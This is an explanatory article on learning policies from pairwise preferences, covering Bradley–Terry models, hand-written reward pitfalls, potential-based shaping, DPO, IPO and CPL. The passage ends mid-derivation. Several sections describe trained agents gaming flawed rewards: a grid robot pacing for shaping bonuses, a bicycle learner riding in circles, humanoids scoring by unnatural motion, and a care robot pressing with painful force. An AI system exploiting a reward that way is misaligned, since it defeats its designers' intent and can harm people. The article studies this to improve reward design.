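# Learning policies directly from pairwise preferences instead of hand-written rewards

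## What does it mean to learn from comparisons instead of a reward?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, learns how to act by trial and error. Usually a designer writes a *reward function*, a rule that gives a number to every step the agent takes, and a training algorithm searches for behaviour that earns a high total. Preference-based reinforcement learning replaces the hand-written reward function with comparisons. A judge picks the better of two pieces of behaviour, and the agent learns from a collection of these choices. Researchers have applied the idea to simulated robots, to Atari games and to language models, where it is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

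The main reason to learn from comparisons is that people can often recognise good behaviour that they could neither score nor perform. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. There is no obvious formula for computing how well the egg is scrambled from the robot's sensor readings, but a cook can watch two attempts and pick the better one.

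### A robot on a grid

Suppose a robot must cross a small grid and reach a goal within 40 steps. Its *state* is the square it is on and the number of steps it has used. Its *actions* are moves to neighbouring squares. A *policy* is the robot's rule for choosing its next action from its current state. The rule may always pick the same action in a given state (east, for example) or assign probabilities (east 70% of the time, north 30%). Running a policy until the robot reaches the goal or runs out of steps produces a *trajectory*, the full sequence of states and actions in one attempt. Many experiments compare only *segments*, which are short stretches of a trajectory.

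Of three attempts, route A takes 4 steps and crosses one wet square, route B takes 6 dry steps around the puddle, and attempt C wanders on dry squares for all 40 steps and never arrives. A designer might write a reward function that gives −1 for every step, +10 for arriving, and −w for every wet square, where w is how bad it is to get wet. The *return* of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards.

| Attempt | Steps | Wet squares | Arrives? | Return |
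|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | yes | −4 + 10 − w = 6 − w |
| B | 6 | 0 | yes | −6 + 10 = 4 |
| C | 40 | 0 | no | −40 |

Route A has the highest return if w is below 2, and route B does if w is above 2. Attempt C never has the highest return, however large w is. The designer's choice of w therefore determines which route the robot will learn, and to choose it, the designer has to express dampness in units of steps.

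### From verdicts to numbers

A *pairwise preference* is a judgement about which of two behaviours is better. The *labeller* who gives it may be a person, a program or an AI model. A labeller who watches A and B and picks A doesn't score either one, say how much better A is, or identify which moves decided the choice. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes preferences between two actions in the same state, between two states, and between two trajectories. It considers trajectories the easiest for the labeller to compare, because the labeller can look at how each attempt turned out. The algorithm must then work out which states or actions were responsible, which is called the temporal credit assignment problem. For example, a labeller who prefers B to A might be reacting to the puddle, or might dislike some other square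 that only A visits.

What we can learn about w also depends on which attempts are compared. If a labeller who follows the example's reward without error prefers A to B, we can infer that w is less than 2. A preference for B over C gives no information about w, because neither attempt touches a wet square.

To recover magnitudes from such thin data, most methods assume that labellers make mistakes in a regular way. The *Bradley–Terry model*, which two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons, makes the chance of preferring one behaviour a logistic function of the difference in their scores. With the return R as the score, it reads:

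P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(R(A) − R(B))))

With w = 1, the returns are 5 and 4, so the difference is 1 and the probability of preferring A is about 0.73. That probability falls to 0.5 with w = 2 and to about 0.27 with w = 3. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

The same formula can be used in reverse to estimate w from the labellers' choices. Suppose labellers compare A with B a hundred times and choose A 73 times. If the step cost and the arrival bonus are already fixed, the value of w that makes this record most probable is about 1. We can estimate the size of w because the labellers were inconsistent. If they had chosen A all hundred times, no finite w would fit best, since lowering w further would always improve the fit a little.

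Only differences in score enter the formula, so adding the same constant to both returns changes nothing. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, note that this ambiguity can harm reward learning. Adding a constant to every *step* leaves the difference unchanged only when the two segments have equal length, and routes A and B have different lengths. Raising the step reward from −1 to 0 while keeping w = 1 changes the returns to 9 for A and 10 for B, which reverses the favourite.

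The scale of the rewards also matters. If the designer multiplies every reward by ten, the best route stays the same, and so does the optimal policy for an ordinary reinforcement learner. But under the Bradley–Terry model, the chance of preferring A rises from 0.73 to more than 0.9999, which implies a judge who almost never makes a mistake.

People sometimes misread a clip or press the wrong key, even on easy pairs. Yet when route B beats attempt C by 44 points, the formula gives almost no chance of a wrong verdict. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the human answers at random, so the predicted chance of picking the higher-scoring option never exceeds 95%, however large the gap. Hejna and colleagues question whether people compare summed rewards at all. They hold that people judge how far each behaviour falls short of the best one available.

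### Two routes from comparisons to a policy

The older and more familiar way to use comparisons has two stages. The first trains a *reward model*, a network that outputs a reward, so that the Bradley–Terry probabilities computed from its outputs match the verdicts as closely as possible. In the second, a reinforcement learning algorithm searches for a policy with a high return under the learned reward, just as it would with a hand-written one.

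In the system that Christiano and colleagues built, the two stages run at the same time. The policy acts and produces trajectories. The program picks pairs of segments, one to two seconds long, and shows them to a person, who can choose either one, call them equally good or decline to compare them. The program then refits the reward model to all the judgments so far, while the policy continues training against its latest version.

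A *direct method* leaves out the reward model and updates the policy directly from the comparisons. It makes the moves in the preferred behaviour more probable relative to those in the rejected one. If the comparison favours A over B, then at the square where the two routes split, the robot becomes more likely to head for the puddle.

The best-known direct method for language models comes from *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023). It treats the prompt as the state and the whole response as one action. Its training loss measures the policy's change relative to a *reference policy*, normally the model before preference training. The derivation starts from the same objective as the two-stage route, and the method still has an implicit reward, which can be computed from the probabilities that the trained policy and the reference policy give to a response. Learning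 "without a reward" here means learning without a hand-written reward or a separate reward network. The method still assumes that some underlying score explains the verdicts.

The two-stage route replaces the hand-written reward with a learned reward model. It keeps the reinforcement learning stage and often a value function, which is also learned and estimates the return still to come from a given state. The direct route removes the reward model, the value function and the reinforcement learning stage. It resembles ordinary supervised learning, with a set of labelled pairs and a single loss to minimise.

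On simulated robot-arm tasks, Hejna and colleagues' method for learning a policy directly from comparisons matched earlier methods based on reinforcement learning, while running 1.6 times as fast and using about a quarter as many parameters. Both approaches still depend on the *preference signal*, meaning everything that produces the training comparisons: the pairs shown, the judge and the standard the judge applies.

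Dropping the reward model means losing a trained model's ability to score attempts that no judge has seen. Wirth and colleagues count this ability as an advantage of learning a score first. It let Christiano and colleagues train agents while people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agents' interactions with the environment.

The reward model's scores may also be wrong. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook treatment of these methods, cites the damage that a poor reward model does to the final policy as a reason for learning the policy directly. In the grid, for example, suppose that labellers have only compared A with B, and that the fitted reward model gives +1 for every step, +3 for a wet square and nothing for arriving. Route A then scores 7 and route B scores 6. This difference of 1 is the same as under the designer's reward with w = 1, so the model predicts the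 verdicts perfectly. But attempt C scores 40, so a reinforcement learner maximising this reward will learn to wander. A few comparisons of B with C would reveal the mistake.

A direct method has no second stage that could exploit errors of this kind, but it is still vulnerable to gaps in the data. Hejna and colleagues note that many different policies can fit a finite set of comparisons equally well, including policies that put a high weight on actions absent from the data. Both routes therefore need a way to keep the policy close to familiar behaviour, and the method of Rafailov and colleagues uses the reference policy for this.

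### Early history

Much of the early motivation came from work on robots. In *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2011) were concerned with swarms of small robots, for which simulators are unreliable and an expert can hardly demonstrate what each robot should do. In their method, a robot demonstrates a policy and the expert ranks it against earlier ones. The program learns to estimate a policy's return from these rankings and uses the estimate to propose the next policy. They described this as direct policy learning, but it would now be considered a two-stage route because it learns a score and then optimises it. In a simulated maze, the robot reached the target after demonstrating 39 policies on average when it used the learned score, compared with 140 for a search that relied on the expert's preferences alone.

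Two further approaches appeared in 2012. In one, which Wirth and colleagues describe, Johannes Fürnkranz and co-workers compared actions instead of whole policies. The program tries each available action in a sampled state, follows the current policy from there, and trains classifiers to predict which action leads to the better trajectory. These predictions rank the actions in each state without a numerical reward. Unlike the two routes above, this method learns a model of the preferences themselves and derives a policy from it.

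*A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, by Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, learns a policy directly from an expert's comparisons. The expert sees two short runs from the same starting state and picks the one closer to the desired behaviour. The program uses these choices to infer a probability distribution over policies, then selects the most probable policy among those it has sampled. In tests on four standard control problems, including balancing a bicycle, a second program with access to a good policy stood in for the expert. The learner acquired the target behaviour in all four without receiving any rewards, which the experimenters used only to score the result.

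Later writers disagree about how to classify this work. Wirth and colleagues list it under direct policy learning, whereas Christiano and colleagues describe it as fitting a reward function, namely the distance to an unknown target policy. The first reading fits the procedure better because the program infers a policy and no reinforcement learning stage follows, although distance to the target serves as a score that explains the expert's answers.

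The two-stage approach then developed faster. *Model-Free Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann, 2016) combined a reward estimated from comparisons with a learning algorithm that needs no model of how the environment responds to actions. A year later, Christiano and colleagues used deep neural networks and contractors, who spent 30 minutes to 5 hours per task comparing clips from Atari games and simulated robots.

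In other versions of the experiments, a program gave the verdicts using the task's own reward, which the learner never saw. This *hidden reward* lets experimenters generate verdicts with little effort and measure success exactly. It also guarantees that a single reward function explains all the verdicts, which may not be true of human verdicts.

In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues published a direct method for language models and observed that earlier preference-based methods generally estimated a scoring function first. Most did, but the direct approach was already more than a decade old. Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli had first tried it on control problems with many steps, and Hejna and colleagues applied it to such problems again in 2023.

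## What work does a hand-written reward demand, and how does it go wrong?

The grid robot's reward formula is short, but writing it required several decisions. The designer first chose which *features* of behaviour to count: steps, wet squares and arrival. The reward leaves out battery use and bumps into walls, so the robot will ignore them. The designer then chose the weights, such as w. The robot takes route A only if w is below 2.

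The designer also decides when the reward arrives and how much delay matters. Many algorithms use a *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. If the discount factor is 0.9 and the wet square is the second on the route, A scores higher than B whenever w is below about 2.9. A robot with w = 2.5 therefore drives through the puddle, but would go around it without discounting.

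The conditions that end an attempt also matter. Suppose w is 1 and a wet square stops the robot for good, ending the attempt. Driving straight into the puddle brings a total penalty of 3, while wandering for 40 steps brings a penalty of 40. A robot that hasn't yet discovered the goal may learn to head for the puddle, because that is the quickest way to stop the step penalties.

Published research often omits these choices. According to *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), only one of ten papers on self-driving fully described its reward function, discount factor, ending conditions and time step. All eight research teams that explained how they designed their rewards had written a weighted sum of features, then adjusted it by trial and error until the trained car behaved acceptably.

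### Sparse and shaped rewards

A *sparse* reward is given only for success, for example 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for everything else. It defines the task clearly but gives an untrained robot almost nothing to learn from. A robot that moves at random may fail many times before it first reaches the goal, and until then every attempt scores 0. Designers therefore often add *shaping* rewards, which are extra rewards for signs of progress. These speed up learning but can also change what the robot learns to do.

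Suppose the designer keeps the original grid reward with w = 1 and adds 3 for every step towards the goal, with no extra penalty for a step back. Over 40 steps, a robot that moves back and forth between two dry squares earns 20 × 3 − 40 = 20. Route A earns 4 × 3 − 4 + 10 − 1 = 17, so the robot earns more by moving back and forth than by reaching the goal.

Route B also now earns a higher return than route A. To get round the puddle, it takes one step away from the goal and five towards it, for a return of 5 × 3 − 6 + 10 = 19. The best plan is to pace back and forth until the last moment and reach the goal on step 40, for a return of 36.

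Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm ran into this problem in 1998 with a learner that rode a simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for progress towards a goal, and it rode in circles.

Ng, Harada and Russell published a remedy in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999). The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), known as its potential. The bonus for moving from s to the next state s′ is:

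F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, which is 1 in the grid. If the potential is −3 times the distance to the goal, a step closer still earns 3, but a step away now loses 3. The intermediate potentials cancel along any trajectory, so the total bonus is the last potential minus the first. A loop therefore earns no net bonus, and every route to the goal from four squares away earns a total bonus of 12.

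| Behaviour (w = 1) | Original return | With 3 per step closer | With potential-based shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | 5 | 17 | 17 |
| Route B | 4 | 19 | 16 |
| Back and forth for 40 steps | −40 | 20 | −40 |
| Pace, then arrive on step 40 | −30 | 36 | −18 |

Ng, Harada and Russell proved that a bonus of this form leaves the optimal policies unchanged, and that no other form can guarantee this in every environment. The proof doesn't ensure that the original reward is correct. If w is wrong, potential-based shaping may help the robot learn the wrong route faster.

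### How well do designers do?

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, watched 30 people trained in reinforcement learning design a reward for an agent in a small grid. Seventeen were PhD students and seven were advanced undergraduates. In the task, called Hungry Thirsty, food lies in one corner and water in another. The agent has 200 steps, and its score is the number of steps on which it is not hungry. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and thirst returns with a 10% chance at each step.

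Participants had an hour to choose a learning algorithm, its settings and a reward function. The reward function had four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The first 12 participants struggled on a 6×6 grid, so the other 18 worked on a 4×4 grid.

Booth and colleagues then computed the best policy under each submitted reward and checked whether that policy achieved the best possible score. Of the 30 rewards, 25 passed when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 passed when they were in opposite corners. By this test, 53% of the participants had written a reward that failed to encode the task.

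One participant assigned −1 to being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 to being only hungry, −0.35 to being only thirsty and 1 to being neither. The ranking looks reasonable, but the best policy under these rewards is to stay at the water and keep drinking, which earns 0.3 per step. Of the participants, 83% ranked conditions by how good they were, but only 30% mentioned how rewards accumulate. Nearly all (97%) shaped their rewards, although every available algorithm could learn from the plain score.

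These participants were already comparing single moments with one another, whereas the algorithm adds up reward over a whole attempt. A labeller comparing two complete attempts would be more likely to notice that one agent never eats.

Booth and colleagues also found that people tune a reward to a particular learning algorithm. Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easier layouts, 15 (68%) had passed over a reward that did better with at least one of three standard algorithms. It was easy for a passed-over reward to count as better, since it needed only four extra satisfied steps per 200-step episode with any one algorithm.

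A larger computational experiment by Booth and colleagues gives stronger support. They ranked 5,196 reward functions by how well agents performed while learning from them. The ranking with a discount factor of 0.99 was almost unrelated to the ranking with a discount factor of 0.8 (correlation 0.07). Both experiments used a single type of task, but it was simple and had an exact measure of success, which most real tasks lack.

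Language models can now do much of the trial and error. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which a model writes candidate rewards in code, trains a policy on each, and revises the code based on the results. These rewards typically far outperform human-written ones on benchmarks, but the benchmarks themselves use hand-written rewards, which can also be wrong.

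On two tasks in which a simulated humanoid must walk or crawl, nine of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward. Two of the researchers rated the behaviour of all nine as unnatural. Simple scripts that hopped backwards or rocked in place scored about as well. In a simulated care task, a robot scored well for scratching a patient's arm, even though it pressed at one point with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

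Giving a language model a more detailed description of the goal doesn't reliably help it write a better reward. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) gave a language model extremely detailed descriptions of the intended reward, but the rewards it wrote were often no closer to the intended one than those it wrote without any description. In their method, language models propose the reward's features and comparisons set the weights.

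### Does a written reward agree with a person?

A direct way to test a hand-written reward is to check whether it ranks behaviour as a person would. *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (Merk, Geles and colleagues) did this for the powerloop, a manoeuvre in which a drone flies a vertical circle. The hand-written reward favoured speed along the target circle, with a weight of 0.5, and penalised drift out of the circle's plane, with a weight of 3. It also included small penalties for jerky commands.

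One annotator compared pairs of 1.25-second simulated flight clips and gave 1,000 usable answers. After setting aside 76 ties, Merk and colleagues found that the annotator preferred the clip with the higher total reward in 561 of the remaining 924 pairs, or 60.7%, compared with about 50% expected by chance.

Merk and colleagues take this as evidence that hand-written rewards miss qualities such as smoothness and timing. That is plausible, but the figure comes from one reward, one manoeuvre and one person. It also depends on which pairs the annotator saw. The program chose many of them because its learned reward models disagreed about which clip was better, and such pairs are probably harder to judge than average.

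Nobody measured how often a second annotator would agree with the first, or how often the first would repeat their own earlier answers. If two people agreed on only 70% of these pairs, the written reward's 60.7% agreement with the annotator would be much weaker evidence against it. Judgements of style vary. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two raters' scores had a correlation of 0.83 on whether a robot completed its task, but only 0.54 on whether it moved naturally. The written reward was still useful despite the low agreement, since policies trained on it flew the loop on a real drone, as did policies trained on the annotator's verdicts.

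### Why keep a written reward?

People can inspect a written reward before training begins. For example, anyone with the grid formula can work out that pacing yields more reward than arriving. A neural network trained on comparisons has no short formula to check this way.

A written reward is also easy to reuse. The same formula applies to a grid with a new layout, whereas a preference between routes A and B may provide little information about routes through that grid. But Booth and colleagues found that many rewards that worked with food and water in adjacent corners failed when the two were further apart.

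A flawed reward still contains information about what its designer wants. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) interprets the reward in light of the situations the designer had in mind. For example, if the grid's designer never thought about ice, the lack of an ice penalty doesn't show that ice is harmless. A robot that uses this method can avoid ice until it has more information.

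Comparisons can help a person correct a hand-written reward. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners to tune eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft must land on a pad. All 11 saw pairs of clips with an expert's judgments, along with the return that their current weights gave each clip. Six also saw a score, from −1 to 1, for how well their reward agreed with the expert.

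Landers trained on those six participants' rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five. The difference was statistically significant, but the groups were tiny. The 20% average had a standard error of 20 percentage points, which is only possible if one of the five rewards worked nearly every time and the other four almost never did. The agreement score saved little labour, as participants adjusted their weights 44 times on average with it and 50 times without it.

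### Repairing a reward with comparisons

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, automate the correction. Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair, keeps the written reward and adds a learned correction, g:

repaired reward = written reward + g(s, a, s′)

The correction is a neural network that takes a state, an action and the next state, and outputs a number to add to the reward for that step. In each round, the program trains a policy on the current reward, then runs it alongside a second policy supplied by the user, such as one that imitates a few human demonstrations. A labeller compares the first policy's attempts with the second's, and the program refits the correction to all the labeller's judgements so far.

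Many corrections could fit the same preferences, so the training loss discourages unnecessary changes. When the written reward already ranks a pair correctly, the loss pushes the correction g towards zero on both attempts. When the ranking is wrong, the loss pushes g towards zero only on the preferred attempt, so g mostly lowers the score of the rejected one. This suits rewards that score bad behaviour too highly, a flaw that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues consider the most common. Both effects weaken as the program collects more pairs that the written reward ranks correctly.

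Suppose the designer of the grid's reward adds a bonus of 3 for every step towards the goal, and a labeller prefers route A to pacing. Both attempts include steps towards the goal, but only pacing includes steps away from it. The natural correction is to penalise steps away, and a penalty of exactly 3 turns the faulty bonus into the potential-based one.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on four simulated tasks with deliberately flawed rewards: setting pandemic lockdowns, giving insulin, merging traffic and watering tomatoes on a grid. A program generated the preference labels from a hidden reward, with Bradley–Terry noise. Each update compared every attempt by one policy with every attempt by the other. The tomato and traffic tasks used 19 attempts from each policy, so they needed 19 × 19 = 361 labels per update. The insulin task needed 1,521 and the lockdown task 6,241.

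After two updates, the repaired rewards produced better policies than rewards learned from scratch in three tasks, and equally good ones in traffic. By the end of the experiments, repair had matched or beaten every alternative on all four tasks, averaged over three training runs. It also beat a version that added a correction to the written reward but had no second policy for comparison. On the tomato grid, that version kept returning to the area around a sprinkler that the written reward overvalued, so it never learned about tomatoes elsewhere.

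The method that learned from scratch failed differently. After 1,800 labels on the tomato grid, it rewarded every visit to a tomato square, while the hidden reward counted only the first visit to each. Its agent stayed on a single tomato square for the same reason that the grid robot paces. Using comparisons instead of a hand-written reward had not prevented this kind of mistake.

Repairing a reward also has limits. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that the final policy is at least as good as the supplied policy when data is unlimited and error-free judgments are based on how far each attempt falls short of the best possible. They also construct a small example in which repair never finds the best policy. In the insulin task, training for much longer on the repaired reward eventually made the policy worse.

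Providing this many labels would also burden human judges. The drone annotator took 4 hours and 43 minutes to give 1,000 answers, including training time for the program. At that pace, a single update in the lockdown task would take about 29 hours, and its attempts are far longer than the 1.25-second drone clips.

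## How is a policy trained on comparisons without a reward model?

Rafailov and colleagues derived direct preference optimization (DPO) for language models by rearranging the objective of the two-stage method so that the reward no longer appears in it. The argument is easier to follow with the fork where routes A and B split. In this example, the fork is the robot's only choice and the penalty for a wet square is w = 3, so the return is 3 for A and 4 for B.

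### Removing the reward from the equation

Once it has a reward, the two-stage route looks for the policy that maximises

average reward − β × KL(π, π_ref)

π is the policy in training and π_ref is the reference policy. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π/π_ref) over the actions that π takes. It is zero only if the two policies are identical, so the second term penalizes π for moving away from π_ref, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty also stops π from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

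Suppose the reference policy takes each route half the time and β is 1. A robot that copies the reference earns 3.5 on average and has no penalty. A robot that always takes B earns 4 but has a penalty of 0.69, which leaves 3.31. The best compromise is to take B with probability 0.731, which earns 3.73 on average and has a penalty of 0.11, leaving 3.62.

A formula gives this optimal policy for any reward r:

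π_opt(y) = π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Here, y is an option, such as a route or a response. Z is the sum of π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β) over all options, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. At the fork, Z is 37.3, and B's probability is 0.5 × e^4 / 37.3 = 0.731.

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) includes a short proof that no policy scores higher on the objective than π_opt. With some algebra, the objective becomes β log Z − β × KL(π, π_opt). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the divergence in the second is never negative, so the objective is highest when π equals π_opt.

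For a language model, Z is a sum over every possible response, which is far too expensive to compute. Rafailov and colleagues therefore solved the formula for the reward:

r(y) = β log(π_opt(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z

The reward of an option is now a log-ratio plus a constant that is the same for every option. The log-ratio measures how much more probable the option is under the optimal policy than under the reference policy. At the fork, the log-ratios are 0.38 for B and −0.62 for A. Adding the constant, log Z = 3.62, gives the original rewards of 4 and 3.

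The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so the constant cancels:

P(B preferred to A) = σ(β log(π_opt(B)/π_ref(B)) − β log(π_opt(A)/π_ref(A)))

The symbol σ stands for the logistic function, and the right-hand side contains only policies. DPO puts the policy in training in place of the unknown optimal one and adjusts it until the formula fits the verdicts. For each verdict in favour of B, the training loss is

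loss = −log σ(β log(π(B)/π_ref(B)) − β log(π(A)/π_ref(A)))

### The loss at the fork

Before training, the policy equals the reference policy, so both log-ratios are zero. The formula gives B a 50% chance of winning, and a comparison that B wins has a loss of −log 0.5 = 0.693. If training raises the policy's probability of producing B to 0.8, the difference between the log-ratios becomes log 4, or 1.39. The formula then gives B an 80% chance of winning, and the loss falls to 0.223.

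Each update raises B's log-probability and lowers A's. The size of the update is proportional to the current policy's implied probability that A is preferred to B, which is 0.5 at the start and 0.2 once the implied probability for B reaches 0.8. Training therefore concentrates on pairs that the policy still ranks wrongly. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the language model's output could degenerate.

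With w = 3, Bradley–Terry labellers choose B in 73.1% of comparisons. The average loss is then lowest when the policy gives B a probability of 0.731, which is the same policy that the two-stage route would choose. With β = 0.5, the optimum is 0.881, because the weaker penalty lets the policy move further from the reference policy. The closed-form solution again gives the same number.

DPO has the same optimum as the two-stage route, but training may not reach it. Rafailov and colleagues tested this with a language model trained to continue film reviews in a positive tone, using a sentiment classifier as the hidden reward. Across 22 training runs covering several methods, DPO achieved the highest reward at every distance from the reference policy. It even beat PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, when PPO was trained directly on the classifier's scores.

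### From one choice to a whole trajectory

When the robot makes several choices, the log-ratio for one action no longer equals the reward for that action, because it also depends on where the action leads. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, derived a version of DPO for this case. Let V(s) be the *value* of state s, which here means the best penalised return still available from s. The optimal policy then satisfies

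β log(π_opt(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)) = r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s)

where a is the action and s′ is the next state. The last two terms are a potential-based shaping bonus with the value as the potential, so the intermediate values cancel along a trajectory. The sum of the log-ratios, multiplied by β, is the return minus the value of the starting state, as long as the value is zero once the attempt ends.

Two attempts from the same starting state share that starting value, so it cancels from the comparison just as Z did. The loss for trajectories is therefore the earlier loss with sums in place of single log-ratios:

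loss = −log σ(β Σ_preferred log(π/π_ref) − β Σ_rejected log(π/π_ref))

This derivation works only if transitions are deterministic, meaning that an action in a given state always leads to the same next state. If transitions are random, V(s′) becomes an average over possible next states, but a trajectory records only one of them, so the values no longer cancel. *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (2024) also concludes that this derivation can't produce the loss when transitions are random. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (2024) relies on deterministic transitions to extend DPO to many steps.

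*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) points out that language models meet the condition. The state is the text so far, and choosing a token (a word or part of a word) adds it to the end. The derivation also requires the attempts to be complete and to start from the same state, so it doesn't cover one-second clips cut from the middle of different attempts.

A single preference between two trajectories affects every step at which they differ. If both trajectories take the same action in the same state, that action's term appears in both sums and cancels. One comparison doesn't show which of the remaining actions led to the preference. This is the temporal credit assignment problem, and the loss can solve it only with many comparisons.

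In 2024, Rafailov and colleagues looked for signs that DPO learns which words in a response are wrong. They took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and inserted two errors, an inflated salary and a more senior position. The trained model's log-ratios changed at the erroneous words and stayed largely the same elsewhere. The result is encouraging, but it comes from inspecting examples and doesn't measure how often DPO identifies the errors.

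### When every verdict agrees

Suppose all labellers choose B. With β = 1, the loss at the fork is −log π(B), which keeps falling as B's probability approaches 1. With β = 10, the loss is lower at every probability above one half, but it also keeps falling as the probability approaches 1. So β, which was supposed to keep the policy near the reference, no longer affects where training ends.

As in the earlier estimate of w, the Bradley–Terry model can fit unanimous verdicts only with an infinite difference in reward, which outweighs any penalty, however strong. Small samples are often unanimous. If 80% of people prefer B, three labellers will all choose B about half the time, and many datasets contain only one verdict per pair, which is always unanimous. DPO then *overfits*, meaning that it trains the policy as if everyone preferred B, even though the sample was unanimous only by chance.

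In practice, β still affects how quickly the policy moves. By the time the loss has fallen to 0.01, B's probability is 0.99 with β = 1 but only 0.61 with β = 10. Stopping training early therefore limits the damage, but the designer has to decide when to stop.

The two-stage approach has the same flaw in theory, but Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues observe that reward models usually underfit unanimous preferences, partly because designers deliberately regularize them. If the fitted rewards for A and B differ by 3, a policy trained with β = 10 chooses B with probability 0.57. This underfitting protects the policy from overconfidence, and DPO lacks that protection because it has no separate reward model.

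Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed identity preference optimization (IPO) as a remedy. IPO replaces the reward, which can grow without limit, with the probability that an option beats a random alternative from the data. This probability can't exceed 1, so a penalty can always balance it. The parameter τ sets the strength of the penalty, as β does in DPO.

At the fork with unanimous verdicts, a random alternative is equally likely to be A or B. B always beats A and counts as winning half its comparisons with itself, so its win probability is 0.75, and A's is 0.25. With these win probabilities as the rewards in the closed-form solution, B's probability is σ(0.5/τ), so the strength parameter τ again affects the policy. B's probability is 0.512 for τ = 10, 0.622 for τ = 1 and 0.993 for τ = 0.1.

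IPO needs neither a reward model nor reinforcement learning. For a verdict in favour of B, its loss is

loss = (log(π(B)/π_ref(B)) − log(π(A)/π_ref(A)) − 1/(2τ))²

The squared term penalizes the difference between the log-ratios equally for overshooting or undershooting its target of 1/(2τ). Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues ran a test with three options and one verdict for each pair, training policies for 18,000 updates and repeating each run ten times. DPO gave all the probability to the option that won both its comparisons at every penalty strength tested, whereas IPO stayed near the reference policy when the penalty was strong. They left tests on language models to later work.

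*Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) describes a drawback of the fixed target. IPO aims for the same gap whether the preferred option is slightly or much better, so it trains the policy too hard on close pairs and too little on easy ones. For example, if a labeller who never makes a mistake prefers route B both to route A, which is one point worse, and to attempt C, which is 44 points worse, IPO sets the same target for both pairs.

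IPO and DPO also share a weakness, because both losses depend only on the ratio between the two options' probabilities. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes that IPO can therefore keep this ratio close to the reference while the individual probabilities drift away. Suppose that the fork has a third exit that appears in no comparison, and that the reference policy takes each exit a third of the time. These two policies then have the same DPO loss:

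| Policy | Route A | Route B | Third exit | DPO loss for one verdict for B (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly takes B | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.223 |
| Mostly takes the third exit | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.223 |

The second policy takes the preferred route less often than the reference policy did. Preferred responses also often become less probable when researchers train language models with DPO. Rafailov and colleagues (2024) show that some decline is unavoidable if the designer first trains the reference policy to imitate the preferred responses, because any move away from that reference lowers the average log-probability of those responses.

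### Judging each action against the best one

Contrastive Preference Learning (CPL), a method from Hejna and colleagues, assumes that labellers compare *regret*, whereas DPO assumes that they compare total reward. Regret is how much each behaviour loses by departing from the best possible one.

To define regret, we need two quantities from ordinary reinforcement learning, without any penalty for leaving a reference policy. V(s) is the return that an optimal policy earns from state s onwards. Q(s, a) is the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The *advantage* of the action is

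Adv(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

The best action has an advantage of zero, and every worse action has a negative advantage. Regret is the advantage with its sign reversed. At the fork with w = 3, V is 4 and turning towards the puddle has a Q of 3, so that turn has an advantage of −1 and a regret of 1. The regret of a segment is the sum of the regrets of its actions.

The two standards predict the same verdicts for routes A and B, since both give a difference of 1. They differ on short clips. Suppose one clip shows the robot moving two dry squares towards the goal and another shows it moving two away. Each clip has a total reward of −2, so a labeller who adds up rewards would choose at random. The regrets are 0 and 4, because the robot that moved away has wasted two steps and needs two more to return. Under the regret model, a labeller chooses the first clip 98% of the time.

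*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) introduced this regret model and found that it predicted people's choices better than summed reward did. Before CPL, algorithms that used the regret model had to estimate how the advantage changed with a learned reward, and researchers had tested them only in simple grid environments.

CPL avoids this by adding a bonus, with strength α, for keeping the policy's choices random. With the bonus included in Q and V, the optimal policy satisfies

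Adv(s, a) = α log π_opt(a|s)

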